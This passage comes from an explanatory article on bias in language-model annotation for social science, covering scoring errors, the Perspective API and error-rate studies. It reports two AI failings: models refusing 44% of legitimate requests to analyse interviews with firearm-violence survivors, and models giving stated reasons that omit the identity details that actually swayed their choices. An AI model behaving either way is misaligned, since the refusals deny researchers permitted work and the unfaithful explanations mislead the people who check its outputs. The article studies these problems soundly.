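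The models also worked only from transcripts, which leave out most of what observers watching a video can learn from a teacher's tone and from seeing who is misbehaving. That would lower the models' agreement with observers and raise their agreement with one another, even if they had learned from different text. Hardy and Kim included smaller text models, built for rating these lessons, to check that the task was possible from transcripts alone. This makes it less likely that missing video explains the whole pattern, but a fairer test would have observers rate the transcripts too.

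The learning gains are another difficulty. A value-added score covers a teacher's whole year, and each model read only a short part of a lesson. Even the observers' ratings were barely related to learning, with a τ between 0.02 and 0.12 on the four aspects in the main analysis. Hardy and Kim partly corrected for noise by using gains on two different tests:

corrected τ = observed τ / √(τ between the two gain measures)

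If the two measures had a τ of 0.25, the correction would double the observed value, but it can't change a positive relationship into a negative one. Random noise in the gains is also a poor explanation for the negative averages, because noise pulls τ towards zero.

Chance could still have contributed to these results. The models rated the same lessons in similar ways, so their results don't independently confirm one another. If most of the models rated talkative classes highly, and the talkative classes in this sample happened to have teachers with low gains, their results would all shift in the negative direction. A second set of classrooms could settle this, but adding more models can't, because the whole dataset covers only about 350 teachers.

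A larger comparison by Kim and colleagues, covering over 350 models mostly from 2024 or earlier, gives some indirect evidence. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Having the same developer raised agreement by only 2 percentage points on these questions, and by 7 on another set. More accurate models also had more similar errors.

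Shared training text could explain why models from rival companies agree so much, but so could questions with a tempting wrong answer, because those are the ones good models still get wrong. Kohli tested the role of difficulty by grouping items by how much people disagreed about them. Difficulty measured this way explained just 7% of the gap between the real vote and independent voting, or 14% with finer groups. That counts against difficulty for people as the main cause, but an item can be easy for people and still mislead every model. To isolate the effect of pretraining, someone would have to train similar models on separate collections of text and compare their errors.

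### When students dispute the labels

Several models can also agree because they follow the same flawed instructions. In *When Youth Enter The Chat*, Santos-Deonizio, Malamut and colleagues (2026) showed four multilingual eighth-graders the labels that GPT-5.1 had given to their talk in a mathematics class. The researchers had picked GPT-5.1 over two other models because its labels best matched those of adult educators.

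The students agreed with most of the labels. But Ximena (a pseudonym) objected when the model labelled "Math pisses me off" as off-task. She had said it while working on a problem, and explained, "I was talking about math but not in a good way". Diego objected when the model labelled his counting aloud as a claim, because he wasn't yet asserting an answer.

Diego also said of one problem, "I feel like it's twenty-eight for some reason". GPT-5.1 labelled this as both a claim and a disagreement. Diego said he was only guessing, and asked, "There's no guess?" The coding scheme had no category for guesses, so adding more models that used the same scheme could not have produced the label he wanted.

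The students' account may be wrong, since people can misremember what they meant. A researcher may also have good reason to separate solving a problem from complaining about it. But a study that then treats "off-task" as a measure of disengagement would be wrong about Ximena, who was working on the problem when she complained. The adults' labels might not reveal this error, because the adults used the same scheme.

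Santos-Deonizio and colleagues studied only four students from one classroom, so their results can't show how common such disputes are or whether they affect some groups more than others. Two of the students used features of African American English, but the researchers didn't test whether this changed the labels.

### When models disagree

On some tasks, models don't even agree. Economists use language models to rate how exposed each occupation is to AI, meaning roughly how many of its tasks AI could do or speed up. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave three models the same task descriptions and rating instructions. Average exposure differed 3.6-fold between models, and agreement was as low as 57%.

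Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* compares GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4.5 and the original GPT-4. Their estimates of average exposure ranged from 14% to 51% of a job's tasks. The share of occupations rated at high risk was 3% with one model and 51% with another. The models' rankings of occupations were barely correlated, so rescaling the scores wouldn't have fixed the disagreement.

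The choice of model also changed the economic results. When Yin and colleagues used the scores to estimate effects on employment, the size of the estimate for individuals varied 2.4-fold across models. The estimate for counties ranged from significantly negative to positive but not significant. The imprecision of the positive estimate may partly explain the change in sign, but the employment data were the same, so the difference came from the scores.

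These models probably also learned from overlapping text, so shared training data doesn't guarantee that models will agree. The wording of the task may matter more. Yin argues in IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026) that "exposure" could mean that AI can do some of a job's tasks, that it can do most of them, or that the job will disappear. If each model uses a different meaning, the average of their scores mixes several constructs and may not measure any of them. A vague instruction to rate "respect" could cause the same problem in a study of conversation.

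### What agreement is worth

Agreement between models is some evidence that a label is right. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items and correct on 290 of those, or 91%, compared with 72% for the majority vote on all items. But all nine were wrong on the other 29, and nine independent models with the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong together. "Correct" also meant the most common human answer, so a prejudice shared by people and models would have counted as correct.

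A researcher who keeps only the speech that every model labels the same way may introduce a new bias. If the models' labels match less often for one group's dialect, the researcher will discard more of that group's speech.

We can learn more about models' error from their disagreement than from their agreement. If two models measure the same thing but score a passage 1 point apart, at least one of them must be wrong by half a point or more. If their scores are identical, both could be exactly right or wrong by any amount.

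Researchers can make a panel of models more accurate by choosing models that make different mistakes. Li, Yu and Li first chose panels of five or seven models for accuracy alone, then replaced up to two models in each. This made the panels' errors 25% to 56% more diverse, by their measure, and raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, even though the new models were individually less accurate than the ones they replaced. But the researchers needed human labels to choose the replacements, and they didn't test whether the new panels treated different groups of speakers more equally.

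## Can the bias change what a study finds?

When researchers use scores to compare groups of speakers or estimate an effect, errors in the scores carry over into the estimates, whether the scores come from one model or a panel. Simple algebra shows how much these errors change the estimates.

### How scoring errors become a false effect

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether group B speaks more warmly than group A. For each speaker,

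model's score = true score + error

A regression of the scores on group membership estimates the difference between the two groups' average scores. Taking the average in each group and subtracting gives

estimated group effect = true group effect + (average error in B − average error in A)

Suppose true warmth averages 3.4 in group A and 3.6 in group B, so the true effect is 0.2. If the model scores group A 0.1 too low and group B 0.4 too low, the estimated effect is 0.2 + (−0.4 + 0.1) = −0.1. The researchers would then conclude that group B is colder when it is warmer. If the model had scored both groups 0.4 too low, the estimated effect would have been correct.

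The average error across everyone is therefore no guide to the damage. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), which is about using models to simulate survey participants, gives the general formula:

bias in the effect = Cov(group, error) / Var(group)

In its example, the model scores half the sample too high by δ/2 and the other half too low by the same amount. The errors average zero, but the estimated effect of group membership is still wrong by δ. This is the covariance between the error and group membership, δ/4, divided by the variance of group membership, 1/4.

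Adding control variables doesn't solve the problem. In an ordinary linear regression, the coefficient from the model's scores equals the coefficient from the true scores plus the coefficient from a regression of the errors on the same variables. Controlling for education, for example, helps only if education explains why the errors differ between groups. A researcher with human reference labels can therefore estimate the bias directly by regressing the errors on those variables.

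A model with high overall accuracy can still bias a study's findings, especially about small groups. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, warn that a model with 95% accuracy can produce arbitrarily large bias. When a study compares yes-or-no labels between two groups, the bias has a limit, but it can be large. If the groups are the same size and 5% of all labels are wrong, the errors can create a false gap of at most 10 percentage points. If one group makes up only a tenth of the sample, all the errors could fall on that group and create a false gap of up to 50 points.

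A more accurate labeller can do more harm than a less accurate one. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 patient records in which a drug raised the odds of a side effect, with a true regression coefficient of 1.0. They compared three imaginary labellers.

| Labeller | Accuracy | Estimated coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of side effects in treated patients and 1% in others | 94% | 0.37 |
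| Misses 3% of side effects in treated patients and 30% in others | 94% | 1.43 |

Randomly flipped labels are equally common in both groups, so they only shrink the measured effect. The other two labellers made fewer mistakes, but their mistakes depended on who had taken the drug.

Cheap scoring lets researchers use large samples, in which even a small false gap can be highly statistically significant. If about 20% of messages are hostile and each group has 100,000 independent messages, a false gap of 2 percentage points is about 11 standard errors from zero.

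### Interviews with Rohingya refugees and their hosts

*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) was an early study that tested for this kind of error in real interviews. It used 2,407 interviews from Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, in which Rohingya refugees and members of the Bangladeshi host community talked about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists coded 789 of the interviews, answer by answer.

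The study used 19 of the sociologists' codes. Some covered concrete ambitions, such as wanting the child to become a doctor, and some covered less tangible aspirations, such as wanting the child to live with dignity. Others covered what the parents could do to help.

Ashwin and colleagues gave the same task to gpt-3.5-turbo, which they call ChatGPT, and two versions of Meta's Llama 2 13B. All three models are now obsolete. Each prompt defined one code and included four worked examples with reasons. For comparison, the team used iQual, a method they had helped to develop, to train a small classifier for each code on the sociologists' labels.

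| Method | Accuracy | Average F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| iQual | 96.9% | 0.54 |
| ChatGPT | 90.9% | 0.41 |
| Llama 2 13B | 85.4% | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 85.1% | 0.27 |

Many of the codes were rare, so a method could be highly accurate just by seldom using them. The F1 score gives no credit for correctly leaving a code out. It combines precision, the share of the assigned codes that are right, with recall, the share of the real cases that the method finds:

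F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

All three language models assigned most of the codes too often, and the excess was much larger for some codes than for others. Secular aspirations were about 1.2 times as common as religious ones in the sociologists' coding, but about 3 times as common in ChatGPT's. A researcher using ChatGPT would have greatly overstated how secular these parents' aspirations were, even without comparing groups.

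The team then regressed each method's errors on the traits of the people interviewed, including refugee status, age, sex, education, income and experience of trauma. For ChatGPT, these traits jointly predicted the errors on at least seven of the 19 codes at the 5% significance level, where chance alone would produce about one. For iQual, they predicted the errors on one code.

Some of this error may not depend on the speaker. The regressions also included the round of interviewing, which was the strongest single predictor of error for two of ChatGPT's codes, secular aspirations and high ability to help the child. Changes in how the team ran or transcribed the interviews could explain that. The evidence that error depends on the speaker is clearer for the code "no ambition", where ChatGPT's error differed by 3.9 percentage points between refugees and otherwise similar hosts, and by 0.6 points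 for each year of the parent's education.

The comparison may also slightly favor iQual. The error regressions cover 667 interviews, but the team held out only 200 from iQual's training. Unless the team took other precautions, iQual had already been trained on many of the interviews it labeled in this test.

### A finding that disappeared and one that appeared

Ashwin and colleagues next ran the kind of analysis a social scientist would publish. They regressed how often each code appeared in an interview on whether the parent was a refugee and whether the eldest child was a boy. For low educational ambition, the results depended on who or what had coded the interviews.

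| Comparison | Sociologists' codes | ChatGPT's codes |
|---|---|---|
| Refugees compared with hosts | Positive, significant | Negative, not significant |
| Eldest child a boy compared with a girl | Negative, not significant | Positive, significant |

A study based on ChatGPT's codes would have missed a difference between refugees and hosts. It would also have reported that parents had low educational ambitions more often for sons than for daughters, which the sociologists' codes did not support. When the team used iQual to extend the sociologists' coding to more interviews, low ambitions appeared less common for sons than for daughters, and the difference was marginally significant.

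The difference in significance proves little by itself, so the regression of errors is a better test. For low educational ambition, ChatGPT's error differed by 1.6 points between refugees and hosts, about 2.1 standard errors. This is only modest evidence because Ashwin and colleagues chose the example from 19 codes. The error differed by 1.7 points between boys and girls, or 3.3 standard errors, which is harder to attribute to chance.

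### Could the translation be to blame?

The parents spoke Bengali or Rohingya. The team transcribed the Rohingya interviews into Bengali, then used software to translate everything into English, so the Rohingya interviews went through one more translation than the Bengali ones. If that extra translation lost some of the meaning, ChatGPT would make different errors for refugees even if it had learned no prejudice about them.

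Translation might also have affected the result for sons and daughters. Bengali uses the same pronouns for men and women, so translation software has to guess between "he" and "she". A wrong guess could change how ChatGPT interprets an answer, though this is conjecture.

iQual did better on the same interviews, which suggests that they still contained most of the information needed. But this doesn't rule out translation as a cause, because iQual learned from the sociologists' labels and could have adapted to quirks of the translated text. A better test would give a multilingual model the Bengali transcripts, or ask the sociologists to code the English versions. Either cause would produce the same wrong coefficient, but better translation would fix only one of them.

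### Results from newer models

Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2025) reached the same conclusion in the journal version of their study, which lists Llama 3, a 2024 model, among its keywords.

*Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a repeat with more recent models. In the study, 46 models coded 150 accounts of unmet needs in a refugee camp, and several were about as reliable as experienced human coders. The study came from KoboToolbox, which offers AI coding in its software.

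This is encouraging about accuracy but provides little evidence about differential error. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the accounts in English, so there were no real speakers and nothing to translate. Agreement with human coders also doesn't show whose accounts a model gets wrong. The models varied in how well they recognized concerns about safety or discrimination, and needs that people only hinted at. If refugees from one group tend to hint where others complain openly, a model that misses hints will undercount that group's needs.

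Yang and Wang provide more direct evidence that the choice of model can change a result. They repeated the coding for two published studies with eight open models, including Gemma 3 27B and gpt-oss-120b (both from 2025), and reran the original analyses.

The first was a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 young American pupils. When people graded the pupils' essays on social studies, the programme had an effect of 0.44. With the models' grades, the effect was always significant but ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. Yang and Wang suggest that models may have systematically marked down essays from the treatment group.

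Random error could explain much of the shortfall, however. If the effects are in standard deviations, as effect sizes usually are, then random error in the grades shrinks them:

expected effect = correlation with human grades × effect with human grades

Gemma 3 27B's grades correlated at 0.65 with the human grades, so random error alone would reduce the effect to about 0.29. The actual estimate was 0.35. The trial therefore shows that the choice of model affects the estimated size of an effect, but it is weaker evidence that the models treated the two groups of pupils differently.

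Random error is a less likely explanation for the second study, because it doesn't usually reverse a result. The study tested whether Russian state television gives officials credit for good economic news more often than it blames them for bad news. In the original study, paid online workers labelled the news items, and officials were about 24 percentage points more likely to appear in connection with good news. Two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, reproduced this finding. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B produced the opposite result, with officials more likely to be blamed.

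Gemma 3 27B and gpt-oss-120b disagreed on half of the items. They may have applied different definitions of attributing news to an official, much as models can differ on what counts as a job "exposed" to AI. The comparison here is between good and bad news rather than between groups of speakers, but the algebra is the same. A model that finds attribution more readily in bad news than in good news will shift the estimate, and a large enough shift will reverse it.

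*Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* used GPT-4o and smaller models to look for signs of mental ill health, homelessness and substance misuse in police reports, and found "limited evidence of any demographic bias". Police officers usually write such reports, so the text probably contains little of the described person's own speech. That would give dialect less chance to affect the labels, so the result may not carry over to interviews.

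### When the model refuses to answer

A model can also distort a finding by leaving some people out. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), researchers asked language models to identify themes in interviews with survivors of firearm violence. On average, the models refused 44% of requests, most often over graphic descriptions. Explicit language and African American English made refusal very likely, and one racial slur made it almost certain, even though the speakers were not using the slur as an insult.

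The refusals removed much of the material the researchers needed. They wanted to know whether young Black men at high risk of violence were also taking sexual risks, and the models often rejected the passages in which the men talked about sex. Even if the models had labeled every remaining passage correctly, those passages would have given a misleading picture of the men's lives.

### How often conclusions are wrong

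These are individual examples, and researchers may be more likely to publish the striking ones. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often model labels lead to wrong conclusions across a wide range of social science. The researchers collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets, including political manifestos, tweets, news and survey answers. They used 18 models from 2024 and 2025, ranging from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o, to produce 13 million labels.

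The team used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another. For example, one hypothesis concerned whether Conservative manifestos take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour manifestos. About half the comparisons grouped texts by information about them, such as the author's gender, and the rest grouped them by whether they contained a certain keyword. For each hypothesis, the team ran one regression with human labels and one with each set of model labels, and treated the human result as correct.

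They distinguished four kinds of error. The table gives the rates for GPT-4o, which did best overall, and Llama 3.2 1B, which did worst.

| Error | What happens | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | The model's labels show a significant difference and the human labels don't | 26% | 26% |
| Type II | The human labels show a significant difference and the model's don't | 32% | 59% |
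| Type S | Both show a significant difference, but in opposite directions | 4% | 16% |
| Type M | Both show a significant difference in the same direction, but of different sizes | Off by 41% on average | Off by 77% on average |

The overall risk leaves out Type M errors:

risk = (Type I rate + Type II rate + Type S rate) / 2

This comes to 31% for GPT-4o and 50% for Llama 3.2 1B. The formula gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. With GPT-4o's labels, a researcher would reach the wrong conclusion 26% of the time when there was no significant difference and 36% of the time when there was one. Even when GPT-4o's labels gave the right direction, the estimate was within 10% of the human one only 2.7% of the time.

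The 31% covers every kind of labelling error, including random mistakes, misread instructions and vague categories, so it does not measure how often inherited bias changes a conclusion. It also excludes any prejudice that the model shares with the human labellers. Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human labellers disagreed, so the rates may differ for the ambiguous remarks that are common in conversation.

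Still, some of the errors were clearly not random. Labels assigned at random produced Type I errors only 8% of the time, compared with 26% for GPT-4o. Random labels contain no information about the groups, so they rarely create a difference between them. GPT-4o's labels must often have varied with group membership in a way that the human labels did not. In the keyword comparisons, the model may sometimes have reacted to the keyword itself. On several tasks, models also led to more wrong conclusions than simulated labels with the same accuracy but random errors.

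More capable models mainly reduced the number of missed differences. GPT-4o's Type I rate was no lower than Llama 3.2 1B's, perhaps because the smaller model's many random errors hid false differences as well as real ones.

### Borderline results and prompt wording

Errors were most common when the human result was close to the usual threshold for significance, a p-value of 0.05. Just above the threshold, the Type I rate approached 70%. This is partly because a difference of 2.0 standard errors counts as significant and one of 1.9 doesn't, so changing a few labels can change the conclusion. Researchers should be particularly suspicious of borderline results from model labels. But errors remained common far from the threshold too, so a very small p-value doesn't rule one out.

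The risk also varied between tasks, from about 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on political ideology and the framing of issues. High accuracy didn't always prevent wrong conclusions. On one task, coding essays for whether the writer mentioned being a housewife, some labels had an F1 score of 0.93 but still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Agreement between human labellers didn't predict which tasks were risky either.

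Baumann and colleagues used another regression to see which factors best predicted a wrong conclusion. It explained only 15% of the variation. Of that 15%, whether there was a significant difference accounted for 57%, the task for 21%, the distance from the significance threshold for 10%, and the F1 score for 8%. Whether the prompt included worked examples accounted for 0.1%, and how detailed it was for 0.01%. The last two figures may understate the value of a good prompt, because any improvement in accuracy counts towards the F1 score instead.

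Prompt wording has a small effect on average, but it can still distort the findings of a single study. By choosing among the 18 models and at least five prompts per task, a researcher could have found a significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. This is unsurprising with at least 90 combinations to try. Even if each had only a 5% chance of producing a false difference, 90 independent attempts would produce at least one 99% of the time.

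False results that researchers get by trying many prompts often disappear with a different model. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) tested 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. One task was to spot AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, which were presumably all written by people. About 73% of the time, a combination that produced a false effect with one model did not produce one with the next model released. In a preregistered test on xAI's Grok 4.20, six of the seven combinations that had produced a false effect with the previous model did not produce one.

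A prejudice that many models share, like the one against dialect in Törnberg's audit, is less likely to disappear in this way. A researcher who repeated a study with another of those models would probably find the same false gap and might take it as confirmation.

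## Why is a biased score hard to trace to its cause?

A researcher who finds a false gap between two groups will want to know what caused it, because the remedy depends on the cause. New labels may fix a bias that came from careless labellers, but if the model learned the bias in pretraining, the researcher may need a different model.

Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't search it for the source of a bias. What a model has learned is spread across billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and no single parameter stores the association between a dialect and rudeness. Companies also change the models behind their services without announcing it, so the version that produced an odd score may no longer be available. Finally, the reasons a model gives for a score may leave out what actually influenced it.

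Some developers release a model's weights, or parameters, so that anyone can download and run it. A few, including the developers of OLMo 2, also release the training data.

| Obstacle | With open weights | With open training data too |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed training data | Remains | Removed, but proving that a text caused a bias still takes retraining |
| Associations spread over many parameters | Remains, but researchers can experiment on the model's internals | Remains |
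| Unannounced model changes | Removed for anyone who keeps a copy | Removed for anyone who keeps a copy |
| Reasons that omit what drove the score | Remains, but researchers can compare the reasons with the internals | Remains |

### How research came to depend on Perspective

Google's Perspective API is the best-documented example of the problems with closed data and changing models. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched the API (a service that other software can send requests to) in 2017. Rieder and Skop's *The fabrics of machine moderation* describes it as a system that websites can use to detect toxic comments automatically.

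Jigsaw trained Perspective solely to score text, using millions of online comments that people had labelled. It returns scores between 0 and 1, and the most widely used score is for toxicity. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Researchers can't prompt Perspective as they would a chat model, so they can't change this definition or ask for a reason.

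Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective API. Social scientists used it to measure online discussion in 50 of them. In another 61, researchers used it to grade or test language models, and in 29 to filter training data. It was free, answered in a tenth of a second, covered 18 languages and carried Google's name. Once it was part of standard benchmarks, researchers also had a strong reason to use it so they could compare their results with earlier ones. Hartmann and colleagues argue that it became the standard for these reasons, not necessarily because it was the most valid measure.

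Jigsaw published more about Perspective than most companies do about their tools, including tests that revealed Perspective's biases. But it didn't document who the labellers were. Its labelling instructions also differed from its public definition of toxicity, which required a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away. Labellers could mark a comment as toxic for either reason alone.

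Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its documentation. The transcript of a 45-second turn, the longest allowed in the Stanford deliberations, might have about 600 characters. An insult at the end of such a turn would not affect the score.

### Why did German look more toxic?

In *Toxic Bias* (2024), Nogara, Pierri and colleagues ran Perspective in September 2022 on about 2.7 million tweets from 11 European countries. The median toxicity score was 0.075 in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and about 0.023 in the other countries.

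To test whether German speakers were just ruder on Twitter, the researchers took 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, translated them into English with software, and scored both versions with Perspective in late 2023. The German version typically scored 0.085 higher. Translation software can soften insults, which could lower the English scores, but Italian tweets scored almost the same after translation into English. The researchers also translated Italian tweets into both German and English, with similar results. This is strong evidence that Perspective was reacting to the language itself.

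At Perspective's recommended cutoff of 0.7, about ten times as many tweets counted as toxic in German as in English translation. Such a bias could easily distort comparisons between countries. Nogara and colleagues point to an earlier study that used Perspective on QAnon Telegram messages and found the German ones more toxic than the English ones. Some or all of that difference could come from Perspective itself.

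Nogara and colleagues report that the gap between a tweet's German and English Perspective scores was larger for tweets with higher German scores (a correlation of 0.9). An uneven gap makes studies that stay within German less safe than a constant gap would. However, part of the correlation comes from how the gap is calculated. It is the German score minus the English score, so any random error that raises the German score also raises the gap.

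The researchers then looked for the cause. In the German-speaking countries, ten exact values made up more than 10% of all scores, whereas scores elsewhere followed a smooth curve. These spikes looked like a fault in the model. Letters such as ä and ö weren't responsible, since German tweets without them had the same spikes and Swedish tweets, which also use those letters, had none. The researchers also couldn't predict from a tweet's words whether it would get one of the ten values. The most distinctive words were common ones such as "nicht" ("not") and "die" ("the"), and tweets without them had the spikes too.

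Without access to the model or its training data, the researchers couldn't trace the cause much further. Someone with access could check whether German labellers had been stricter, whether the German comments came from an unusually hostile website, or whether the software was at fault. Hartmann and colleagues describe Perspective's biases as "measurable but not explicable". The same is true of its tendency to flag African American English, which could come from the labellers, their instructions or the choice of comments.

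### Results that changed when the model did

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time. It had good reason to, since slurs and coded language change, and earlier versions had known biases. But users couldn't choose a version, and Jigsaw said it couldn't announce every update.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how Perspective's scores for the same text changed over time. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 text fragments that Perspective had scored by September 2020. When they rescored the unchanged fragments in February 2023, the number labelled toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper's text gives 49%). The average score fell from 0.29 to 0.19.

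A social scientist who scored one set of comments in 2020 and another in 2023 could therefore have reported that online discussion was becoming more civil when only the scorer had changed. If an update reduced a bias against one group, that group would also have appeared to become more civil faster than others.

Pozzobon and colleagues found that retraining Perspective also changed the results of HELM, a public benchmark that used Perspective to rank 37 language models by how often they produced toxic text. When the team rescored the models' outputs in April 2023, HELM was only about six months old, but the main toxicity figure changed for 13 models and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd, where first is the least toxic.

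These results show that Perspective scores from different dates aren't comparable, but not which version was more accurate. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to record the date of scoring and to rescore old texts before comparing them with new ones.

### What the closure leaves behind

Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so researchers will no longer be able to rescore text with it. Jigsaw won't help users move to another service. It says it is closing Perspective because AI has advanced and demand for a separate toxicity tool has fallen.

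Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores to compare new tools with Perspective, but not to test a new explanation of the German scores, because that would require altering a text and scoring it again. The team has asked Jigsaw to release the model versions for each language, the labelling guidelines and the remaining score distributions.

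Hartmann and colleagues also set out ten requirements for a replacement. Several would make biases easier to trace, such as fixed versions that researchers can cite, open weights and training data, and a public account of who labelled the data and how. But publishing details about labellers can threaten their privacy, and nobody has yet found a lasting way to fund such a tool. The requirements are untested, since Hartmann and colleagues didn't build anything to meet them.

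None of the existing alternatives would solve the problem. Detoxify is open, but its developers trained it on data Jigsaw released, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service's "latest" setting. Models such as Llama Guard let researchers define harmful content themselves, but the results then depend on a prompt that researchers may not record.

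Switching to a general-purpose chat model may not remove Perspective's influence either. Google and DeepMind have reported using Perspective to filter pretraining text, so its tendency to flag African American English may have helped make the dialect scarce in later models' training data. How much this affects any current model is unknown.

### Do a model's stated reasons help?

Unlike Perspective, a chat model can generate a reason for its score. GPT-4 produced a one-sentence reason with every rating in the Stanford deliberations. A researcher might hope these reasons would show when a speaker's identity affected a rating.

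Experiments suggest that a model's explanations can omit what influenced its answers. In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), the gender and social identity of people in short scenarios strongly affected GPT-4o's answers, but its explanations never mentioned either as an influence. A Claude model's explanations often did mention social identity, for example when it declined to speculate about drug use on the basis of race.

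Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, asked six models to choose the better of two texts and give a reason. Each text came with a label about its author, such as "educated" or "uneducated", and the researchers swapped the labels to see whether the choice changed. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories. The table shows the change in how often a model chose the first text, in percentage points, and the share of its reasons that mentioned the label.

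| Model and texts | Label | Change in choices | Reasons mentioning the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, stories | Educated or uneducated | 65 points | 1.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, stories | Old or young | 29 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B, stories | Educated or uneducated | 74 points | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B, factual answers | Black or white | 3 points | 46% |

Qwen3-235B's stated reasons often included race when race had little or no effect on the choice, and rarely included education when education had a huge effect. Searching the reasons for identity words would therefore have pointed to the wrong bias. Gender labels had small, inconsistent effects and appeared in no model's reasons. With only 100 pairs, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of a few points. Several of the models date from 2024, and an explicit "uneducated" label is much cruder than anything in a normal transcript.

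*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for subtler effects in seven models, mostly from 2025. The models wrote out their reasoning before deciding on job candidates, loan applications or university applicants. The researchers changed one detail at a time. They counted a bias as hidden if the detail had a significant effect on decisions but the model cited it in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision flipped.

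Researchers found hidden effects of gender, race or religion of roughly 2 to 6 percentage points, all in favour of women and minority groups. One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. Its explanation for the rejection was the applicant's debts, and its explanation for the approval was that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Either explanation would look reasonable to someone who saw only that one.

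Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details much more often. It mentioned one detail related to race in 67.5% of responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Some mentions came with a disclaimer that the detail was irrelevant, and the researchers still counted these. The mentions give a reader more to check, but neither a mention nor a disclaimer proves whether the detail affected the decision.

The exact figures are less certain than the general finding. Another language model wrote the altered applications and may have changed more than the intended detail. The model that judged whether a reason cited the detail agreed with human annotators 84% of the time. The finding also comes from yes-or-no decisions about applicants, so the effects on a warmth or respect score could be larger or smaller.

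### Which sentences moved the score?

Instead of asking a model for its reasons, researchers can remove parts of a text and see how the score changes. SHAP, a widely used method of this kind, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing credit among team members:

credit for a sentence = average, over every order of adding the sentences, of (score after adding it − score before)

Suppose a model scores a passage 3 without sentences A and B, 4 with only A, 3.5 with only B, and 5 with both. Sentence A adds 1 point if it is added first and 1.5 if it is added after B, so its credit is the average, 1.25. Sentence B's credit, calculated the same way, is 0.75. Together they account for the full 2-point rise. Long texts have too many possible orders to try them all, so the software estimates the average.

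*From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) compared SHAP with language models' own accounts of which sentences mattered. The transcripts came from American primary-school mathematics lessons, which trained observers had rated from 1 to 7 for the quality of the teacher's feedback. SHAP picked out the ten most influential sentences for eight small models trained on these ratings. Nine prompted models, including versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, listed ten sentences as most influential. The researchers then deleted the chosen sentences one at a time and rescored the transcripts.

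They concluded that SHAP was more faithful, meaning it better identified what drove the scores. The evidence for this is mixed. Deleting a sentence lowered the score by an average of 0.018 points when SHAP had chosen it for a small model, and by 0.017 when a prompted model had chosen it for itself. The largest average change, 0.039, came from deleting sentences that Qwen3 235B had chosen for itself. The two tests used different scorers, so they don't directly compare SHAP with the models' own choices.

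When the researchers tested both ways of choosing sentences on the same small models, deleting SHAP's sentences had a clearly larger effect, as expected, because SHAP had chosen them by examining those models. More tellingly, deleting the top SHAP sentence often changed the prompted models' scores a lot too. But even the best small model was off by an average of 0.96 points, no better than giving every lesson the same middling score, so a faithful explanation of its scores may reveal little about good teaching.

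The prompted models also listed sentences without explaining their scores, so the study provides little evidence about written reasons. Still, the two methods shared only one or two of their ten sentences on average, so a researcher would get a very different account depending on which method they used.

Even an accurate list of influential sentences may not reveal a bias. If a remark in a dialect lowers a warmth score, SHAP can identify the remark but can't show whether its meaning or its grammar was responsible. And if the speaker uses the dialect throughout, its effect may be spread over so many sentences that none of them stands out.

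### Looking inside the model

When a model's weights are open, researchers can also study its activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates as it reads a text. This is part of a field called interpretability. Units called neurons produce these numbers, and one approach is to look for individual neurons that respond to race or ethnicity. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) reports finding such neurons, but reversing the sign of the most active ones did not remove the models' biased behaviour.

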